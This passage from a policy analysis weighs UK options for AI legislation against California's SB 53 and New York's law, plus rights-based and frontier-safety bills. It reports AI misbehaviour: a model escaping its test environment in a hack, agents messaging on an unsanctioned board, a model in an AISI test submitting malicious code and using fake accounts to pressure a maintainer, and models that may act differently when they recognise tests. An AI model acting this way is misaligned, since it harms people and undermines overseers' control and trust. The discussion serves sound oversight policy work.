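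In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first public accusation of an SB 53 violation. It alleged that OpenAI had broken its own safety commitments when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI told Fortune that it was confident it had complied (Nolan, 2026). The attorney general's office said only that it was committed to enforcing state law. The Midas Project's founder told Fortune that the possible violation was especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little.

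California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has since announced an investigation into the Hugging Face hack. SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the hack, but the state could still seek a penalty if the company failed to follow its published framework. The latest reports show no penalty under the law. Other states have used different powers. Fifteen jointly demanded answers from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, and Alabama opened its own investigation, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

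Checking whether a company follows its framework requires access to the company. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) warned that the state would have to depend on journalists, whistleblowers and its own suspicions. The hack supports that warning. Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, could investigate it only because OpenAI gave them access. OpenAI limited them to 18 days of activity, and they agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked.

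On 9 September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 813, which sets criteria for approving independent organisations to verify AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors by 2029. Xinhua reported that the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, objected that California was setting its own standards while national and international ones were still being developed, which is the usual argument for waiting. But SB 53 still does not require developers to hire an auditor, and someone has to work out how to audit a frontier model before any government or treaty can sensibly require audits.

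### Whether companies leave

OpenAI warned in 2024 that companies would leave California if SB 1047 became law. According to a statement defending the bill, preserved by Longterm Wiki, moving would not help them, because the bill applied to companies doing business in California wherever they were based, and the technology industry had wrongly predicted the same thing about the state's data privacy law.

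No major developer is known to have left California or withheld a model there because of SB 53. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex about a month after the law took effect. South Korea's AI Basic Act did not deter companies either. OpenAI opened an office in Seoul in September 2025, nine months after the National Assembly passed it, and Anthropic announced its own Seoul office the next month.

This is good evidence that developers will put up with disclosure rules, but much weaker evidence that they would put up with stricter ones. California's legislators noted in SB 53 that the main developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, so the Act required little new of them. California also had 32 of the world's top 50 AI companies when SB 53 passed, according to Mintz (2025), and a company with its head office and most of its researchers in the state has strong reasons to stay. SB 1047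 would have been a better test of how companies respond to costly rules, but Newsom vetoed it.

### Washington's attempts to override the states

Unlike Britain, American states risk having their laws pre-empted, which means that Congress replaces or blocks them with federal law. Under its own terms, SB 53 will give way if this happens.

In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a budget bill of a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. Supporters of pre-emption then tried to add it to the annual defence bill. Thirty-six state attorneys general wrote to Congress to oppose this (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up*, 2025), and Congress left pre-emption out of the bill.

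Donald Trump signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 that told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws. According to IAPP, the order relies on Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to federal broadband funding. Kilpatrick's *From Transparency to Oversight* notes that the order cannot override a state law by itself. Hochul still signed the RAISE Act later that month.

Congress has since considered replacing state laws with federal ones. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would stop states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. In exchange, large developers would have to address and disclose catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. A Senate draft in September would also override state AI laws, but it would go further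 by giving AI companies a duty of care and letting the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

The United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law in September, and in November *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) still treated SB 53 as a source of evidence for a future one. Any bill that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse. The drafts suggest that the state laws have made pre-emption harder to achieve, because those who want to remove them now have to offer federal duties in return. If the Senate's version became law, much stronger national rules would replace California's Act.

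### What the UK can take from these laws

No higher legislature can override an Act of the UK Parliament, and British courts cannot strike one down. In the United States, companies can challenge disclosure rules as a breach of their constitutional right to free speech, as Elon Musk's company xAI did when it sued California in December 2025 over a separate law on training data. That argument would be much weaker in Britain. The American government could still put pressure on British ministers through trade, but a statute would remain in force unless Parliament changed it.

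Having fewer developers puts Britain at a disadvantage, though a smaller one than it seems. New York's law covers models that companies develop, deploy or operate even partly in the state, according to IRMI, and Parliament could use similar wording. Google DeepMind is based in London, and other leading developers have offices there. Parliament could require companies without a UK office to appoint a local representative, following South Korea's example. Enforcement would be harder if a developer refused to comply. California can pursue a company where its managers and researchers work, while Britain might only be able to restrict sales, which would also hurt British customers.

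A British copy of SB 53 would probably not drive anyone away, but it would add little, because developers already publish their frameworks and risk summaries online, where AISI can read them. Incident reports are confidential. SB 53 lets California's officials pass them to the state's legislature, governor and agencies, and to the federal government, but does not mention foreign governments. Parliament could require developers to send such reports to AISI as well, but it should not copy the American definition of an incident. A duty to report any model that escapes its test environment, whether or not it hurts anyone, would have covered the Hugging Face hack.

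Britain is also better placed than California to check what companies tell it. In California, an emergency management office receives the reports, while Britain's AISI already has researchers who test frontier models. AISI has no legal right to access those models, but a statute could provide one.

SB 53 also shows how a country could legislate before a treaty and avoid conflicting rules later. California can designate a federal incident-reporting rule that is at least as strict as its own, and a developer that follows the federal rule then counts as complying with the state's. A UK Act could let ministers do the same with rules agreed under the Manchester Compact. British duties would apply in the meantime, and companies would not have to report the same incident twice once an agreement existed. The most important condition is that the replacement be at least as strict, because otherwise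 a weak international agreement could lower British standards, much as New York lowered its fines to match California's.

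## A rights-based AI Bill covering all sectors

The laws in California and New York apply to a few companies that train very large models. Two of the leading proposals for a UK AI Bill would also cover employers, councils and police forces that use AI. One is Lord Holmes of Richmond's Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill, which he first introduced in November 2023. The other comes from the Joint Committee on Human Rights (JCHR), which on 14 September 2026 set out what a more demanding bill should do but did not draft one.

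### Lord Holmes's Bill, clause by clause

Holmes's Bill has only nine clauses because it leaves most of the detail to regulations that ministers would make later. Clause 1 would require ministers to set up an AI Authority, which would mainly coordinate other regulators. It would make sure they took account of AI and treated it consistently, look for gaps between their responsibilities, review whether existing laws could deal with AI, and accredit independent auditors. It would also monitor how well the whole system worked (Holmes, 2025, *AI Regulation Report 2*).

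Clause 2 lists principles for the Authority, starting with the five in the Conservatives' 2023 white paper. It adds that businesses should be open about their AI and test it thoroughly, that AI should not discriminate unlawfully, and that any burden on business should be proportionate to the benefits. The Authority would only have to "have regard" to these principles, so it could depart from one if it had good reasons. Nobody could sue an employer for breaching the fairness principle, because the duty applies to the Authority.

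Clause 3 asks the Authority to set up sandboxes with other regulators. Ministers have since adopted that idea in their Regulating for Growth Bill.

Clause 4 would require any business that develops, deploys or uses AI to appoint a responsible officer. The officer would have to ensure that the business used AI safely and without discrimination. They would also have to ensure, as far as reasonably practicable, that the data used in the AI was unbiased. Companies listed on a stock exchange would have to name the officer in their annual reports.

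Clause 5 contains the most demanding requirements for companies. Anyone training an AI system would have to give the Authority a record of the third-party data and copyright material they used, and assure it that they had consent. Suppliers of AI products would have to give customers warnings, labels and a chance to refuse consent in advance. Businesses would also have to let accredited auditors examine their systems. Clause 6 would require a long-term programme of public engagement, and the last three clauses cover definitions, start dates and the power to make regulations, including ones that create offences and fines.

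Both versions of the Bill lapsed, the first when Parliament dissolved for the 2024 general election. Between the two versions, the new Labour government seemed to move closer to Holmes's position. It agreed with the Commons science committee that AI needed its own legislation and promised to consult shortly, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025). But the legislation it had in mind would cover only developers of the most powerful models, and peers were still asking for the consultation in June 2026.

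### The Lords debate of June 2026

Holmes raised the question again in the Lords on 4 June 2026, in a one-hour debate (Parallel Parliament, 2026). He told peers that AI was rejecting young job applicants who did not know it was involved and would have little redress if they did. He also argued that clear rules help business, citing telecoms, where he said regulation had helped a British industry grow.

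Most of the speakers wanted new legislation but disagreed about what kind. Lord Thomas of Cwmgiedd, a former Lord Chief Justice, wanted one set of principles and preferably one regulator. Lord Harper, a Conservative, opposed a single regulator but supported a short Act that would require existing regulators to apply common principles. Baroness Harding, another Conservative, wanted a commission first, like the Warnock committee on human fertilisation. A commission would be thorough but slow. Ministers set up the Warnock committee in 1982, it reported in 1984, and Parliament passed the resulting Act in 1990.

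Baroness Lloyd of Effra, answering for the government, repeated that regulators should deal with most AI at the point of use. In January ministers had written to 19 regulators asking each to publish a plan for enabling safe innovation with AI. Harper then asked why the government had dropped its commitment to legislate. Lloyd replied that AI has many applications and that regulators understand the risks and competition in their own sectors.

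That is a reasonable case for regulating AI by sector, but it does not explain the change of policy, because AI had just as many applications when ministers made the promise in 2024. Harper's question also slightly misdescribed the promise as a commitment to legislate across sectors, when it covered only the most powerful models. Ministers can therefore reject Holmes's Bill without breaking their word, but they still have to introduce the narrower law they promised.

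Holmes also asked the minister, Lloyd, what happens in a field that has no competent regulator. She began her answer by saying that all regulation balances consistency against other aims. Recruitment is one field without a competent regulator. The Ada Lovelace Institute had raised gaps in employment and recruitment with the JCHR the previous October, according to Computer Weekly's *UK's 'deregulatory' AI approach won't protect human rights*.

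### What the Joint Committee on Human Rights found

The JCHR began its inquiry in July 2025. It received more than 70 written submissions and held ten evidence sessions with academics, campaigners, regulators, technology companies and the minister. The committee has six MPs and six peers. Half are Labour, and the rest are Conservatives, Liberal Democrats and a crossbench (independent) peer. Ten members were present when the committee agreed the report, which has 20 recommendations and 39 conclusions, according to *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026).

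Witnesses told the Joint Committee on Human Rights about harms that were already happening, including sexualised deepfakes of women and girls, software that profiled prisoners in ways that disproportionately affected Black and minority ethnic people, and systems that flagged workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause. The committee's report concentrates on equality, privacy and the right to an effective remedy.

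The committee found problems at each stage of an AI system's life. Regulators lack power before a system is released. Once an organisation is using the system, the people affected often do not know it is being used, and even experts may not be able to explain why it produced a particular result. If the system causes harm, the victim may not be able to tell which company was responsible or which regulator to approach.

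The committee was especially critical of how the law divides responsibility between companies. Most duties fall on the organisation that uses an AI system, and the developer can often pass liability to it by contract. A small employer that buys a recruitment tool may therefore be held responsible for bias it did not create and cannot easily detect. The committee wanted whoever is best able to prevent the harm to be responsible for it.

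The lack of a general duty on developers to prevent discrimination by their customers' systems is a stronger argument for a new law than the number of regulators is. Ministers could improve coordination by giving regulators more money and clearer instructions, but they could not create this duty without new legislation.

### The bill the committee wants

The JCHR wants Parliament to put broad principles in an Act and leave the detail to codes of practice, which are quicker to update. The Act would sort AI systems by risk. Tools for shopping, planning social events or simple administration would have light requirements, and riskier systems would have "proportionately more demanding obligations".

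The Bill would ban some uses of AI. The committee's candidates are "subliminal techniques, emotional inference or inappropriate use of profiling or biometric data", but a public consultation would decide the final list. Emotional inference means using AI to guess how people feel, for example from their faces or voices. The EU bans this at work and in schools, except for medical or safety reasons, so a general British ban could go further.

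The committee would also prohibit very powerful systems that risk widespread and very serious harm, including by escaping human control. This ban fits awkwardly with the rest of the bill because it depends on predicting what a system might do, whereas an inspector could identify the uses covered by the other bans. It could also make the bill harder to pass, because MPs who support better rights for job applicants may not agree to ban a type of AI that does not yet exist.

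Systems that pose a high risk to human rights would need approval before anyone could supply or use them. The committee calls the EU's AI Act "a useful point of departure" for its proposals on due diligence, but its approval requirement would be stricter than the EU's. Under the EU Act, most companies that sell high-risk systems for decisions about people will assess their own compliance. If a British regulator had to approve every recruitment and credit-scoring tool, it would need a large expert staff from the start and would have to decide which software updates needed fresh approval.

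Every company in the supply chain for a high-risk system would also have a duty of due diligence. For example, a model's developer might have to test it for known biases, the company that turned it into a recruitment tool might have to test the tool on realistic job applications, and the employer might have to check the results for its own vacancies. The duties would depend on each company's role and how serious the risk is, according to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026).

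Organisations would have to tell people when they used AI in ways that could significantly affect them, and what they used it for. The committee also wants stronger data protection rules on automated decisions. It does not consider a "human in the loop" meaningfully involved if that person merely approves what the software recommends.

Finally, the committee wants an independent regulator to oversee all this. It would write codes of practice, monitor harms, punish companies that broke the rules and take complaints from the public. Rijo reports that it could also take systems off the market. Holmes's Authority would have a much smaller role.

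### Giving full effect to the Framework Convention

The committee wants its bill to give "full effect" to the Framework Convention. The bill would therefore turn the treaty's general duties, such as those on remedies, risk management and oversight, into rules that British regulators and courts could apply.

Parliament could pass the bill before the convention had enough ratifications to take effect, and people in the UK would have the new rights even if it never did. Ministers could then ratify the convention with the necessary British law already in place, as they did with the Istanbul Convention.

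Such an Act would also make it easier to decide how the treaty should apply to private companies. If Parliament had already placed binding duties on companies throughout the supply chain, ministers would have little reason to rely on voluntary measures instead of applying the treaty's duties directly.

But the treaty does not require some of what the committee wants, such as prior approval or a single AI regulator. So someone could support ratifying it and still think the JCHR's bill goes too far.

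In a March 2025 debate, Lord Clement-Jones asked the government for its plan for the convention (Parallel Parliament, *European Convention on Human Rights*, 2025). Peers were still asking in June 2026.

### A rejected job applicant

Suppose a supermarket chain receives 2,000 applications for its graduate scheme. It buys software that scores each applicant's CV and recorded video interview, then ranks the applicants. A recruiter looks over the ranking and invites the top 50 to meet the managers. One applicant, who has a strong regional accent and a good degree, gets an automatic rejection email the next morning.

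The applicant may never find out that software was involved. The supermarket must publish a privacy notice that explains how it uses applicants' data, but it only has to tell them specifically about automated decisions if no person was meaningfully involved. It can say that its recruiter made the decision, and the applicant cannot know whether the recruiter watched any of the interviews or just spent two minutes approving the list.

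If the recruiter was meaningfully involved, the applicant cannot use the safeguards for automated decisions. They can still ask for a copy of their personal data, which the employer must normally provide within a month. The copy might include their score, but it would not show how the software scored everyone else.

The applicant would need that comparison to prove discrimination. Under the Equality Act 2010, an employer can be liable if its selection method puts people of a particular race, sex or other protected group at a disadvantage, unless it can justify the method. If the software gives lower scores to applicants with foreign accents, an applicant from abroad might have a good claim for indirect race discrimination, but would first need facts from which an employment tribunal could infer it. The supermarket and its supplier hold most of those facts. Applicants could once send an employer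 a formal questionnaire, and tribunals could draw conclusions from a refusal to answer, but Parliament abolished this procedure in 2014.

The applicant in this example would probably have no discrimination claim, because a regional accent is not normally a protected characteristic. The rejection would be lawful even if the software misjudged the applicant's ability because of their accent.

Pa Edrissa Manjang's case shows how hard these claims are to bring. Manjang, a Black courier for Uber Eats, lost access to the app in 2021 after failing its facial recognition checks, and brought a race discrimination claim. The Equality and Human Rights Commission and a trade union helped fund it. Uber settled in 2024, so no tribunal ruled on whether the technology had discriminated. Most rejected applicants don't have this kind of support and would gain much less from a claim.

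The table compares the law today with the two proposals.

| | Today | Lord Holmes's Bill | JCHR's proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning that AI was used | Specific right only if the decision was fully automated | Labels for customers, which might not cover applicants | Notice and an explanation of how the employer uses AI |
| Checks on the software before use | No general requirement | Audits by accredited bodies | Due diligence, and prior approval if high-risk |
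| Responsibility for bias | Mainly the employer | The employer's AI officer, as well as existing law | Each company in the supply chain |
| Where to complain | Information Commissioner, or an employment tribunal for discrimination | The same | A single AI regulator as well as existing routes |

Holmes's Bill would do less for this applicant than he suggests. Its labels are for customers, and a job applicant is not the supermarket's customer. The responsible officer might notice the problem with accents, but the applicant would have no new right to an explanation. Ministers could add that right through the regulations, if the Bill's wording allowed it.

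The JCHR's proposals would help more. The supermarket would have to tell applicants about the software, and its supplier would have to check it for unfair effects before selling it. If the software guessed applicants' enthusiasm from their expressions, the proposed ban on emotional inference might make that illegal. But an explanation of what an employer uses the software for may not tell an individual applicant why they scored badly, so the codes of practice would have to cover that.

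Even with better information, the applicant might struggle to win a claim. *Written evidence (RAI0087) submitted to the Joint Committee on Human Rights* (2026) proposed compulsory bias assessments for high-risk systems and a "reverse burden of proof". At present the employer has to disprove discrimination only after the applicant has produced some evidence of it. With a full reversal, the employer would have to show from the start that its system was fair. That would make good claims much easier to bring, but also weak ones. Compulsory assessments seem the better first step, as long as applicants can see the results.

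### A missed deadline and a joint letter

Governments normally have two months to respond to a committee's report, so the JCHR expected an answer by 14 November. Ten campaigners and researchers wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, on 17 November to complain that none had appeared. Their organisations included Big Brother Watch, JUSTICE, the Public Law Project and the children's rights group 5Rights. Privacy International also noted in *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* that the deadline had passed "with no commitments".

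Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026) calls for a bill with duties on companies throughout an AI system's life, bans on uses incompatible with human rights, and a well-funded independent regulator. It also calls for the bill to ratify the Framework Convention and contain no exemptions that would weaken people's rights.

The last two requests need some adjustment. Ministers ratify treaties, so a bill could prepare for ratification or require it, but would not normally ratify the convention itself. A bill without exemptions for defence and national security would go well beyond the treaty, and the security services would strongly oppose it. The campaigners may think going further is right, since police and border authorities make some of the most serious decisions about people, but they cannot rely on the convention to justify it.

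Privacy International, one of the signatories, told the JCHR that AI should be treated like any other technology and have to comply with human rights law. Ministers also say existing law applies to AI as it does to other technology. Privacy International and ministers disagree about whether that law works when people cannot see how an organisation made a decision.

### Whether existing regulators are enough

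Defenders of the current system can point out that several regulators told the committee they were held back more by a lack of resources than by a lack of legal powers, according to Computer Weekly's *Transnational AI regulation needed to protect human rights in the UK*. A new AI regulator would cost money and compete with existing regulators for the few people who understand both the technology and the law. It could also create confusion. If a biased recruitment tool broke data protection law, equality law and the new AI Act, three regulators would have to decide which of them should investigate.

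Even with more money, regulators would not have the power to check a recruitment tool before its release. Regulators are also better placed to judge whether they can use their own powers than whether people outside their remit lack protection.

A recent competition case also shows what new powers can allow an existing regulator to do. In the June debate, Lord Black of Brentwood pointed out that Google had just offered publishers more control over how it uses their work, after the Competition and Markets Authority introduced binding requirements for its search service. He concluded that ministers should enforce existing law, but the authority could impose those requirements only because Parliament had given it new powers over large technology companies in 2024.

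Harper's short Act may be the best compromise for people who dislike the idea of a new regulator, because it would make existing regulators follow the same principles. However, it would not help people in fields with no regulator, and it would not require employers to tell anyone about their software. Parliament could add a general right to notice and make a named regulator responsible for recruitment. The result would be close to a small version of the JCHR's bill, without the prior approval.

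### The burden on firms

Lord Young of Acton, a Conservative, told the Lords that more red tape would help large companies, which can afford compliance departments, at the expense of "scrappy upstarts". He also said AI companies already have a commercial reason to make their products safe, citing Anthropic's decision to give its Mythos model to the AI Security Institute for testing.

The point about small companies is strong, especially against Holmes's Bill. Clause 4 applies to any business that uses AI, so a café that writes its menus with a chatbot would need a responsible officer. Under the Bill's principle of proportionality, ministers might keep that officer's duties light, but it would be simpler for the Act to exempt low-risk uses. The JCHR's risk tiers largely solve this problem, though the EU's forecasts suggest that a start-up selling recruitment software would still face large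 fixed costs.

Young's other argument does not work for most uses of AI. A company that sells recruitment software has to satisfy employers, who want to fill vacancies quickly and cheaply. Rejected applicants are not its customers, and they usually do not know the software exists, so they cannot complain about it. Employers may care about missing good candidates, but they will rarely find out whom the software missed, so the market gives the company little reason to fix the problem.

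Prior approval would be the most expensive part of the JCHR's plan, and nobody has published a reliable estimate of its cost. The regulator could limit delays by approving each product once instead of for each employer. Parliament could also start by requiring due diligence and disclosure, then require prior approval for particular uses once the regulator had enough staff and had seen which products caused harm.

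### Whether one law can fit every use

Lord Markham, a Conservative former health minister, thought no single regulator could cover business, health, education, defence and the media. Baroness Antrobus, a Labour peer, argued more specifically for treating defence separately. She described an American strike on a school in Iran that killed more than 150 people, in which the targeting system worked so fast that nobody checked whether its database was up to date. A rule written for recruitment software would have done little to prevent that failure.

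Lord Thomas took the opposite view, based on his experience of the law. The problems that AI raises for lawyers, such as confidentiality, bias and automated decisions, also arise in other sectors. He therefore wanted common principles that each sector could adapt.

Some AI rules can apply across all sectors, while others need to be specific to each. The duty to tell someone that AI helped make an important decision about them can be much the same in a bank, a hospital and a housing office. Accuracy standards need to vary because a mistake in a cancer scan matters far more than one in a film recommendation. A general Act would work best if it set common duties on disclosure, record-keeping and complaints, and left technical standards to regulators that know each field. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' preference for principles and codes allows for this, but the single regulator it proposes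 would need to leave medical devices to the medicines regulator, and defence would need its own rules.

Young also wanted ministers to pursue international rules through trade agreements, starting with the United States. The JCHR agrees that governments should cooperate on common standards, but does not think Britain should delay its own law until they do. Its chair, Alex Sobel, said that no country yet had an approach "fit for purpose" and that protections could not wait. That seems right for disclosure rules, which would help people in Britain whatever other countries did.

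### Public opinion

Polls suggest that most people in Britain want AI regulated. Clement-Jones told the Lords that the Ada Lovelace Institute had found 89% support for an independent AI regulator with enforcement powers. In a survey published in 2025 by the same institute and the Alan Turing Institute, 72% said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% two years earlier.

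These answers do not settle which bill Parliament should pass. It is easy to support a regulator when the question does not mention its cost, and many of the same people might be just as happy with stronger powers for the Information Commissioner. According to Clement-Jones, 48% rejected the idea of lighter rules to keep pace with other countries. Public support for a regulator is therefore much broader than support for keeping stricter rules than Britain's competitors.

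## A frontier AI safety bill with a regulator able to stop models

The Joint Committee on Human Rights wants a bill that would cover employers, councils and police forces. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee is more concerned with the companies that build the most powerful models. It published its report, *Guardrails for growth*, on 18 November 2026. Seven of the committee's 11 members are Labour MPs, including the chair, Liam Byrne. Two are Conservatives and two are Liberal Democrats.

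The committee argues that safety rules would help the economy because people and businesses will not use AI widely unless they trust it. It cites OECD estimates that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to British labour productivity growth. At the top of that range, the committee expects up to £38 billion of extra output a year and an economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years. The bottom of the range would give less than a third as much. The figures do not show how much of the gain depends on regulation, so the case for a bill rests mainly on the dangers of AI.

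The report identifies ten gaps in the UK's safeguards. The committee thought closing them might take a combination of targeted laws against known risks, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, a set of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention on AI safety.

The duty to prevent harm is the broadest of the domestic measures. British employers already have a similar duty under the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, which requires them to protect workers "so far as is reasonably practicable". Inspectors can enforce it against dangers that no specific regulation mentions. A duty on AI developers could likewise cover dangers that Parliament had not foreseen. But AI developers, unlike factory owners, do not have a century of accidents to learn from, so they would have little idea what the duty required until a regulator or court told them.

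### What MPs heard in October

The committee questioned 11 witnesses on 13 October 2026. Daniel Kokotajlo, who resigned from OpenAI over safety, told MPs that the industry's tolerance of risk was "catastrophically high" (Koopman, 2026, *AI firms taking 'catastrophically high' risks, ex-OpenAI researcher warns MPs*). He said he had felt pressure to soften his public statements and that some internal research and forecasts had gone unpublished. Steven Adler, another former OpenAI researcher, described resistance inside the company to calling its technology dangerous.

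Adler left OpenAI in late 2024 and accepted that the culture might have changed since, so the testimony is weak evidence about how the company behaves now. It is better evidence that the people who know most about a model's dangers work for the company that wants to sell it, which is a lasting problem.

MPs then put these claims to representatives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, who are listed as witnesses in the committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026). Byrne, the committee's chair, who wanted new rules, said afterwards that the hearing had revealed "disarray among the tech giants over the rules needed to keep us safe". Officials had also admitted that the government had not decided how or when to act, according to the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). If the companies do disagree, Parliament cannot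 expect them to settle on one voluntary standard, but it also has no agreed industry standard to put into law.

### What the AI Security Institute's tests found

The strongest evidence for new powers comes from AISI. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to take over AISI's small, weakly defended test network. By 1 December two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest network, without human help, in every run they completed. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra, the newer model, was $168, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026).

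AISI had switched off the models' safeguards for this test. The network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start, so a well-monitored company would be harder to attack. Even so, an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded. These results came out after the committee had published its report. They suggest that Parliament should give a regulator flexible powers, because models can improve this much in less time than a contested bill often takes to pass.

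In a July 2026 AISI test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The model had internet access and its cyber safeguards were off. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), which AISI published in October, reports that no harm resulted. Newer Claude models attacked less often when AISI repeated the scenario, but their outputs also described it as a test more often, which makes the improvement hard to interpret.

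That incident began in a government test, so Parliament should not assume that only companies have trouble containing models. Opponents of a statute can also point out that AISI made all these discoveries without legal powers. But a discovery protects people only if somebody acts on it, and at present the developer decides whether to.

### Defining harm, getting access and checking claims

The first gap the committee identifies is that nobody in government has defined which harms and levels of risk are acceptable. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds for severe risk, but each chooses its own. The committee wants the government to decide what risks society should accept and to answer to Parliament for the decision. This is sensible, because a company that profits from releasing a model should not decide alone how much danger the public faces.

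Such a bill will be hard to put into practice. *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026), describes continuing disagreement about what the risks are, how likely they are and how to reduce them. Nuclear regulators can set limits on the yearly chance of a death because engineers can estimate how often pumps and valves fail. Nobody can reliably make such estimates for an AI model, so the first thresholds would probably have to describe abilities instead, such as whether a model can break into a defended network unaided. Ministers could set these thresholds in regulations that Parliament had to approve, and a regulator would apply them.

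The second gap is access to models, which AISI now gets by agreement. The committee wants statutory powers, but their usefulness would depend on which version of a model they covered. The version that customers use refuses many dangerous requests, so testers need one without those safeguards to find out what the model can do. They may also need the company's internal test results. A law that guaranteed access only to the public version would give AISI less than some developers already provide. A regulator could demand the version without safeguards and fine a company that refused, while AISI did the testing.

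Third, the committee wants independent verification of companies' safety claims. Developers mostly publish their own assessments, and outside evaluators see only what the company shows them. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) reports that Anthropic recently redacted much of an evaluator's evidence about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. A company may have good reasons for redactions, such as hiding a weakness from attackers, but readers cannot check those reasons.

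A regulator could approve the evaluators and receive their full reports, even if the public saw shorter versions. It should also stop developers from replacing evaluators whose findings they dislike. Evaluators who depend on a few large companies for work have a reason to be lenient.

### Controls before release

The fourth gap is that no UK safety law specifically controls training, containment or the use of models inside the company that made them. AISI warned the prime minister in a letter of 29 November that companies were using AI to build their next models, so a model may do important and risky work long before anyone can buy it. The committee wants controls on this work, including enforceable containment rules.

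British inspectors could visit Google DeepMind in London, but most leading developers train their models abroad. Medicines law offers a partial solution. Britain's medicines regulator inspects foreign factories, and although it cannot close them, it can keep their products out of the country. An AI regulator could similarly require a developer to show how it had contained a model during training before selling it in Britain. This would not work for a model that the company used only internally.

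Fifth, the committee wants developers to provide evidence of safety before release. In April 2026 ministers were asked about requiring independent assessments even earlier, before companies develop AI with dangerous offensive capabilities. Narayan repeated that most AI systems should be regulated at the point of use, according to Parallel Parliament. That does not answer the question, because AI with such capabilities is the most likely exception.

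Britain already requires this kind of evidence from the offshore oil industry. After 167 people died on the Piper Alpha platform in 1988, operators had to produce a "safety case", a documented argument that they had identified the major hazards and controlled them. Regulators must accept it before an installation can operate. An AI developer could write a safety case for a model, with AISI's test results as part of the evidence.

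A safety case for AI would be less reliable than one for an oil platform. Testing can reveal dangers in a model but cannot rule them out in every situation, especially if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. The regulator would therefore have to judge the developer's safeguards and monitoring plans as well as the test scores. Parliament would also need to decide whether companies had to wait for approval or only submit their evidence. Requiring approval would give better protection, but a slow regulator could delay harmless releases.

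### Incident reports and the power to stop

The sixth gap is that UK law has no general duty to report serious AI incidents. A company must report many personal data breaches to the Information Commissioner, normally within 72 hours, but that duty wouldn't cover a model that escaped its test environment without touching personal data. After the Hugging Face hack, Dame Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee, asked Narayan which reporting rules applied and whether voluntary commitments were still enough. In her letter of 4 September 2026, published as the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she noted that OpenAI's agents had communicated through an unsanctioned message board.

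Byrne's committee wants reporting to be compulsory. Before the October hearing, it asked the four companies whether they would accept a duty to report deception, circumvented safeguards, unauthorised copying and evidence that human control might be failing (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee*, 2026). This list is broader than the definition in California's law, which did not cover the Hugging Face hack.

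Taken literally, the list is too broad. Researchers routinely provoke deceptive behaviour in experiments, and a separate report on each case would make the serious ones hard to find. A regulator could require a quick report whenever a model affected systems outside a test or escaped its containment, and a periodic summary of the rest. It would also need the power to fine companies that failed to report.

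The seventh gap the committee identifies is the lack of any power to restrict or halt a model's deployment. Suppose AISI concludes on a Friday that a model due out on Monday would help amateurs break into hospital networks. Currently, it can warn the developer and ministers, but the developer can still release the model. With the powers the committee wants, a regulator could intervene over the weekend.

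Restricting a model will often be better than halting it. The regulator could limit it to approved security teams until hospitals had fixed the weaknesses, or make the developer turn off one ability. If companies already relied on the model, the regulator could order the developer to return to an earlier version so that their services kept working.

Under health and safety law, an inspector who finds a risk of serious injury can issue a prohibition notice that takes effect at once and normally stays in force during an appeal. An AI regulator would need a similar power, because a company could otherwise release the model while a tribunal considered the case. Parliament should also guarantee a fast appeal, since a mistaken order could cost a developer a lot of money in a few weeks.

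### Open weights, liability and whistleblowers

The eighth gap concerns irreversible releases of model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on suitable computers. Some developers publish them, which lets researchers study the model and businesses use it without sending data to another company. Publishing the weights also lets people remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

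The UK has no special safety check before a company publishes a model's weights, and the committee wants stronger safeguards. It is particularly worried that Chinese developers are releasing more open-weight models, which are cheap, easy to adopt and hard to control. A regulator could require extra evidence before a British company published weights for a model above a danger threshold. The regulator could do little about a Chinese company's model beyond ordering British websites to stop offering the download and British businesses to stop using it.

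Ninth, the committee found the routes to compensation inadequate. Someone harmed by a model can sue for negligence, but must show what the company did wrong. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes producers liable for some injuries and property damage from defective products even if they were not careless, but it is unclear whether the Act covers software sold on its own. A new Act could settle this, and the courts would enforce it when victims sued.

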